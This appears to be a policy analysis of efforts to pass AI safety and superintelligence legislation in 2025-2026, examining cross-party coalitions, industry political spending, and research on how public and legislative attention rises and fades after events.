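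Bannon and Sanders agreed on more than the event suggested, at least on paper. Bannon had signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and the bill Sanders introduced a week after the assembly would also prohibit superintelligence. But Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers", and signing the statement didn't commit him to the details of Sanders's bill.

Bannon also has no vote in Congress. He can make it more respectable for populist Republicans to criticise AI companies, but a bill needs votes from Republican senators, and most of them take their cues from Trump. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). As a progressive Democrat, she was already one of the easiest senators for Sanders to win over.

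The Statement on Superintelligence may have been a better start at winning support on the right than the assembly. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, among the statement's signatories. Evangelicals are a large part of the Republican electorate and have their own reasons to object to machines that rival human beings. A pastor's objection also sounds less like a Democratic position than a scientist's call for regulation does.

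### Whether to settle for a weaker bill

A coalition that wide may agree only on very mild measures. Suppose all 56 Democrats in the next Senate support independent audits and a power to suspend dangerous models, but the four Republicans they need will accept only the audits. The bill that gets 60 votes will then contain only the audits.

Whether that is a good bargain depends partly on each bill's chance of becoming law. If the strict bill has a 5 percent chance and the mild one a 30 percent chance, the mild bill is the better bet as long as it would do more than one-sixth (5 ÷ 30) as much good. By that reasoning, supporters of a strict law should usually be willing to compromise.

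The calculation leaves out what happens after a law passes. A mild law could set up an agency and reporting rules that a later Congress could strengthen, or it could let lawmakers say they had dealt with AI and move on. Such a law would do real harm if it also overrode stricter state laws, which is why the wording on state laws matters so much in the current negotiations.

A bill can become stronger without losing cross-party support. The British government's first draft of the Climate Change Act aimed to cut emissions by 60 percent from their 1990 level by 2050. Ministers raised the target to 80 percent before the bill passed, on the advice of the new Committee on Climate Change, and the other parties supported the change. But a distant target is easier to support than the taxes and building rules needed to meet it, and British parties have argued about those ever since. A coalition on AI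 might likewise agree in principle that AI must not cause a catastrophe, then disagree about which tests companies must run.

Some campaigners would rather wait for one party to win and then act fast. The first US state laws on catastrophic AI risk give some support for this approach. They passed in 2025 in California and New York, both controlled by Democrats, and require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The laws might still not have passed if Democrats in those states had insisted on equal numbers of Republican supporters.

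Laws passed by one party alone also have a mixed record of survival. No Republican in Congress voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, in 2010. By 2017, millions of people depended on the law, and a Republican attempt to repeal its main provisions failed in the Senate, 49 to 51. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which also passed with only Democratic votes, did worse. In 2025, Republicans cut back many of its clean energy tax credits in the same bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium.

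An AI safety law might be more like the tax credits. Patients notice when they lose their insurance, but until something went wrong, hardly anyone would notice if the government stopped auditing AI models. A law needs defenders in both parties more when people don't see its benefits.

For now, one party mostly can't pass AI laws alone in Washington. Trump can veto bills he dislikes until January 2029, and the procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority excludes rules that affect the budget only incidentally. One party can still pass AI laws alone in the states it controls. The two strategies can help each other, since a cross-party Senate vote protected state laws like California's and New York's from the moratorium.

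### Organised opposition

When campaigners start to succeed, the people who would lose from a new law have more reason to organise against it. In November 2009, a year after the Climate Change Act passed, the former Conservative chancellor Nigel Lawson founded the Global Warming Policy Foundation to challenge Britain's climate policies. Opponents of AI regulation also kept trying to block it after the 99–1 vote. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

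The AI industry has also put a lot of money into elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million. Its first public target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored his state's AI safety law. By the spring of 2026, committees tied to AI and cryptocurrency were spending millions of dollars on competitive congressional races, according to Viral Trends Report.

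Recruiting from both parties does not protect a coalition from industry spending, because the industry's political committees also support candidates from both. Republicans who back AI regulation are especially vulnerable because the president opposes it, and a well-funded challenger can defeat them in a primary, where only the most committed voters turn out. Democrats face the same threat from industry money but have less to fear from their own leaders.

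Donors fund both sides of the debate over AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour safeguards. The donation may help Republicans who would otherwise be alone, but it also lets opponents describe the whole cause as one company's attempt to hold back its rivals.

A public list of supporters therefore carries a risk that the threshold model leaves out. It shows hesitant lawmakers that they would have company, but it also shows the industry whom to attack, and the first few Republicans on it are the easiest to defeat. Campaigners could reduce this risk by keeping early signatures private until there are enough from both parties, because a committee can more easily afford to make an example of two senators than of 20.

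## How fast attention rises and how long it lasts

A cross-party coalition takes months or years to build, but the public attention that makes lawmakers want to join one may last only days. The value of a burst of attention therefore depends on how quickly a legislature can act and how much interest remains when it does.

### Four different speeds

Attention moves fastest online. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) used about 43 billion tweets to measure how long hashtags, the labels users put on posts about a subject, stayed among the 50 most used worldwide. The average fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016.

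News coverage lasts longer. The media storms that Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave studied stayed on the front page of the New York Times for 16 days on average. That average is higher because they didn't count bursts shorter than a week. A front page also has limited space, so a new story can push out an old one that reporters are still covering. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) looks for storms across hundreds of outlets, using software to group articles about the same story. Its data for 2020 alone include nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 sources.

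Hearings usually come weeks after an event. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, about seven weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China broke on October 29, 2026, and he testified to a Senate committee 35 days later, on December 3. Statistical studies measure the delay less precisely. Walgrave and colleagues counted news stories and hearings by the month, so they couldn't tell a delay of five days from one of 20.

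Bills can appear sooner, often because someone had already started writing them. Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban on superintelligence 15 days after Coxon's post. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), they had announced the plan on September 3, five days before the post.

Laws usually take years. California passed its law on catastrophic AI risk about 30 months after the pause letter, and Britain's Climate Change Act took more than three years from the first bill. An emergency can shorten this to weeks, as in 2008, when Congress passed a bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

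| Activity | Measure | Example | After Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online attention | Time among the top 50 hashtags | 11.9 hours in 2016 | 115 million views by the next day |
| News coverage | Length of a media storm | 16 days | New developments for at least three weeks |
| Formal acts | Time from event to hearing or bill | 35 days to a hearing on Nvidia | A Senate investigation in 1 day, a bill in 15 |
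| Law | Time from event to passage | 30 months in California | None by early December |

These speeds measure different things, so one can't be calculated from another. A hashtag leaves the top 50 when 50 others overtake it, even if people use it as much as before, so 11.9 hours isn't how long people stay interested in a subject. How fast legislatures respond also depends on their calendars. Coxon's warning came shortly before the House broke for the midterm elections, and the same warning in January might have led to several hearings within weeks.

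### Why popular topics fade sooner

Between 2013 and 2016, hashtags reached about the same peak as before but rose and fell more steeply. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found a similar change in Google searches, Reddit comments, cinema ticket sales and phrases in books, in some cases over many decades.

They explain it with a model in which topics compete for limited attention. People imitate each other, so a new topic grows quickly, but then they get bored and move on to newer ones. If people produce and read posts faster, they also get bored faster. The number of tweets with top hashtags did double, from about two million a week in late 2013 to four million by the end of 2016.

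Visits to Wikipedia pages and citations of scientific papers hardly sped up. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that popularity matters less where people are looking for knowledge. They didn't study legislatures, which probably resemble both social media and places where people look for knowledge, since lawmakers' posts may follow the pace of X but committees can do research at their own pace.

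### Outside shocks and word of mouth

The shape of a burst of attention can help show what caused it. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, give two examples. Google searches for "tsunami" jumped immediately after the Asian tsunami of December 2004, then declined slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" built up before a film's release and fell about as gradually as they had risen. The tsunami was an outside shock that many people noticed separately, while interest in the film had spread by word of mouth.

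Crane and Sornette then tracked daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90 percent had few views or fluctuated at random, but roughly 500,000 had a clear burst. If A(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, it fell approximately as

A(t) ∝ 1/tᵖ.

The larger p is, the faster interest fades. Even without sharing, views taper off gradually, because some people hear about a video today and watch it next week. Sharing slows the decline further, since each viewer can bring in others, who may also delay. The table shows the most common value of p for each pattern and the decline it implies.

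| Cause of the burst | Rise | p | Views on day 10 as a share of day 1 | Views on day 30 as a share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | Sudden | 1.4 | 4% | 1% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | Sudden | 0.6 | 25% | 13% |
| Word of mouth throughout | Gradual | 0.2 | 63% | 51% |

Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of their views that came on the busiest day, so the videos were bound to differ somewhat in how fast their views declined. The rise before the peak is a better test of the model. As the model predicts, videos with the slowest decline had grown noticeably before the peak, while the others had not.

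In this model, a burst of attention fades quickly when each person prompts, on average, far fewer than one other person. The rough estimates for ControlAI's supporters and for Congress in September 2026 are both in that range.

Coxon's own post faded even faster than the first row of the table predicts. It had 115 million views by the day after he posted it and gained about 54 million over the next four days. With a p of 1.4, it would have gained about 97 million. X's recommendation system may stop showing people old posts. People also kept discussing the subject in other posts, including those about Amodei's essay, so the views of one post are a poor measure of how long people cared about the warning.

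A sudden rise in attention doesn't prove that an outside event caused it. In *Unraveling the Origin of Social Bursts in Collective Attention*, De Domenico and Altmann (2019) reproduced extreme bursts with a model in which some users have far more connections than others and people pay most attention to influential accounts. A single share by an account with a huge following can therefore make word of mouth look like many people reacting to the same news.

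Still, outside events seem to explain most bursts of attention on Twitter. *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter* (Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues, 2011) followed hashtags through the network and found that spread from user to user played only a minor role. This supports the view that most members of Congress who spoke in September 2026 were reacting to the same news. But "outside" means outside Twitter, so it includes television, where producers may be copying one another.

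### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public interest in most important domestic problems follows a regular course. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, divided it into five stages:

1. Experts or campaigners are worried, but the public isn't. The problem itself is often at its worst.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
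3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the current arrangements.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. A newer problem often takes its place.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though agencies and programmes created earlier usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle when only a minority suffered from it, when a majority or a powerful group benefited from its causes, and when it wasn't exciting in itself. AI risk meets the second condition, since companies, investors and users all benefit from rapid development. It fits the first less well because an AI catastrophe could affect everyone, though nobody is suffering from one yet. It also fits the third less well because AI systems may keep producing incidents that attract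 attention.

Downs based the stages on his own observation, not on measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea with 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Peters and Hogwood counted each time the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, then sorted the changes by decade and policy area.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. But a peak is weak evidence for a cycle, because any number that varies has a highest value. The share of changes that fell in the peak decade also varied widely. It was 67 percent for environmental policy, which peaked in the 1970s, but only 29 percent for natural resources, which also had an earlier surge in the 1930s.

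The public did not always become interested first. Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks in changes to organisations with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem in 12 areas. Public concern peaked in the same decade as these changes in seven areas and a decade earlier in four. In social welfare, the government was most active a decade before public concern peaked.

They concluded that crises follow a different course, because people can't lose interest in a world war while it is going on. The evidence supports Downs's general point that attention comes in bursts, but not that the bursts follow a fixed sequence or last a fixed time. Data by decade can't show whether attention to AI will fade within months.

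### Which disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that makes the public and politicians pay more attention to a problem. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found very different political effects.

In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. The damage was easy to see, and public anger ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the spill. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The harm was much harder to see, and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power, so the accident had less concrete results.

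Interest groups also affect what happens after a disaster. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland reports that they often try to widen attention or contain it. In his lecture slides, he adds that his model of how disasters gain attention, which includes media coverage, damage and the number of people speaking about the issue, fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because there is "more politics" in earthquakes.

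The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened people who followed AI, but it left no visible damage like the oil-covered beaches of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In that respect it was more like Three Mile Island. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill less than two weeks after the attack, and in early August the administration began a voluntary security review of advanced models, but Congress passed no law. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told AP, in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If he is right, a visible disaster would do more than warnings to make Congress act, though by then it might be too late to prevent the worst harm.

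### What happened to the wave of 2023

The warnings of 2023 also led to a burst of Senate hearings and forums. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May, and Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July. From September to December, Chuck Schumer held nine private "Insight Forums", where senators heard from executives, researchers, unions and campaigners. Only one of the nine had "doomsday scenarios" in its title.

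On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Two days later, at Sunak's Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models.

Later results were less substantial. Schumer's group published its "roadmap" in May 2024, a year after Altman's hearing. It recommended at least $32 billion in spending on AI and called for safeguards, but AP found "little follow up". Hindustan Times likewise reports that such working groups and committees got no further than basic proposals and road maps. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

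Attention to AI in general fell much less. Stanford HAI counted 22 percent fewer witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025 than in 2023, but still more than five times as many as in 2022. Its international count of AI mentions in legislatures was still rising in 2024.

Attention to catastrophic risk probably fell further, though these counts don't measure it separately. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 had become the AI Action Summit by February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. That month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

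Interest revived briefly in June 2025. At a House hearing that month, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Transformer compared the mood with that of spring 2023 and said it might last longer this time, but acknowledged that this could be wishful thinking. That week, the Senate was considering whether to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

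Some lawmakers' renewed interest did last. Nathaniel Moran, who asked at the hearing about AI systems doing AI research, later co-sponsored the kill switch bill and helped found the House's AI safety caucus. Ro Khanna, who asked about independent checks of safety standards, proposed a federal regulator the day after Coxon's post.

### Whether the 2026 wave is fading

Search data can't show whether interest has fallen since September, because Trump changed the words people use. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reports that US searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after Trump adopted it as a name for AI. Searches for AI fell, and the new name didn't catch on in the rest of the world. Americans who searched for the phrase in October may have been worried about extinction, or may only have wanted to know what Trump meant.

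A good answer requires a monthly count of news stories or speeches about losing control of AI, with the same counting method used before and after September. Chueri and Törnberg's method could produce this count for parliaments, but their data end in April 2026. Researchers would also have to compare the count for Congress with counts from earlier election years, because members always make fewer speeches in October, when they are away campaigning.

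The evidence is mixed. In November, the Nvidia scandal gave Congress a newer and simpler AI story. According to Lau and colleagues, it led members of both parties to push for stricter limits on chip exports in the defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported adding some. This route is faster than the one most AI safety bills take, because Congress passes the defence bill every year. But keeping chips from China is a different aim from keeping AI under human control.

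The issue of data centers also moved forward in Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance an energy permitting bill that includes protections for electricity customers, two months after its sponsors introduced it. No AI safety bill had got that far. When Meta's Alexandr Wang warned about superintelligence that month, an early report on the reaction included only two members of Congress.

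On the other side, House members had founded the AI safety caucus, and Trahan was still working on her bill. WPXI reported in early December that calls for Congress to intervene were getting louder and that the Nvidia hearings had added to the urgency. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin guessed that AI had been the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in the midterms. He expected the number of AI measures that both parties could support to keep growing, though he thought Trump's veto would block a strong standalone law.

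Statements probably peaked in mid-September, since dozens of members had spoken within three days and few could keep up that pace. The work that followed was quieter and covered a wider range of subjects. The number of posts probably fell sharply, but the number of members working on AI bills may have grown.

### Whether each wave starts higher than the last

Campaigners sometimes hope that a failed burst of attention will leave something behind, such as an agency, expert staff or a drafted bill, so that the next burst starts from a higher level. Downs expected this too, writing that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention afterwards than those the public hasn't yet discovered.

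Peters and Hogwood report that activity in five policy areas was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This overstates the increase, partly because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than 12, which makes later activity look greater. Also, one of the five areas, education, had its highest total in the last period, so it has no later period to compare. The table shows their figures recalculated per year for all the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

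| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. The Cold War probably explains much of the rise in defence and international affairs, so the data are only weak evidence of a lasting effect.

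The AI case looks stronger at first because the number of hearing witnesses stayed far above its old level after 2023, and people reused what the first wave had produced. WLRN describes the bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz as "revived", and Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an AI bill together in November 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in September 2023. ControlAI opened its briefings with the extinction statement of May 2023 and asked the British government to keep an earlier promise.

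But AI also became much more capable and more widely used between 2023 and 2026, so Congress might have paid more attention in 2026 even if the first wave had no lasting effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare countries where the 2023 warnings led to new institutions with similar countries where they didn't, and see which legislatures responded faster in 2026. Bursts of attention also leave opponents better organised. The industry's political committees, for example, didn't exist in 2023.

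Whether a program survives also depends on who created it. In 1997, the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for natural disasters. When an earthquake struck near Seattle in 2001, people credited the project with limiting the damage. The Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, thinks it was easy to end because an agency director had created it without a mandate from Congress and few local supporters fought for it.

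Trump's Super Intelligence Force is as easy to remove as Biden's executive order on AI was, since Trump or a later president could abolish it without asking Congress. The House caucus is also fragile, because its members can lose interest or leave office after losing an election.
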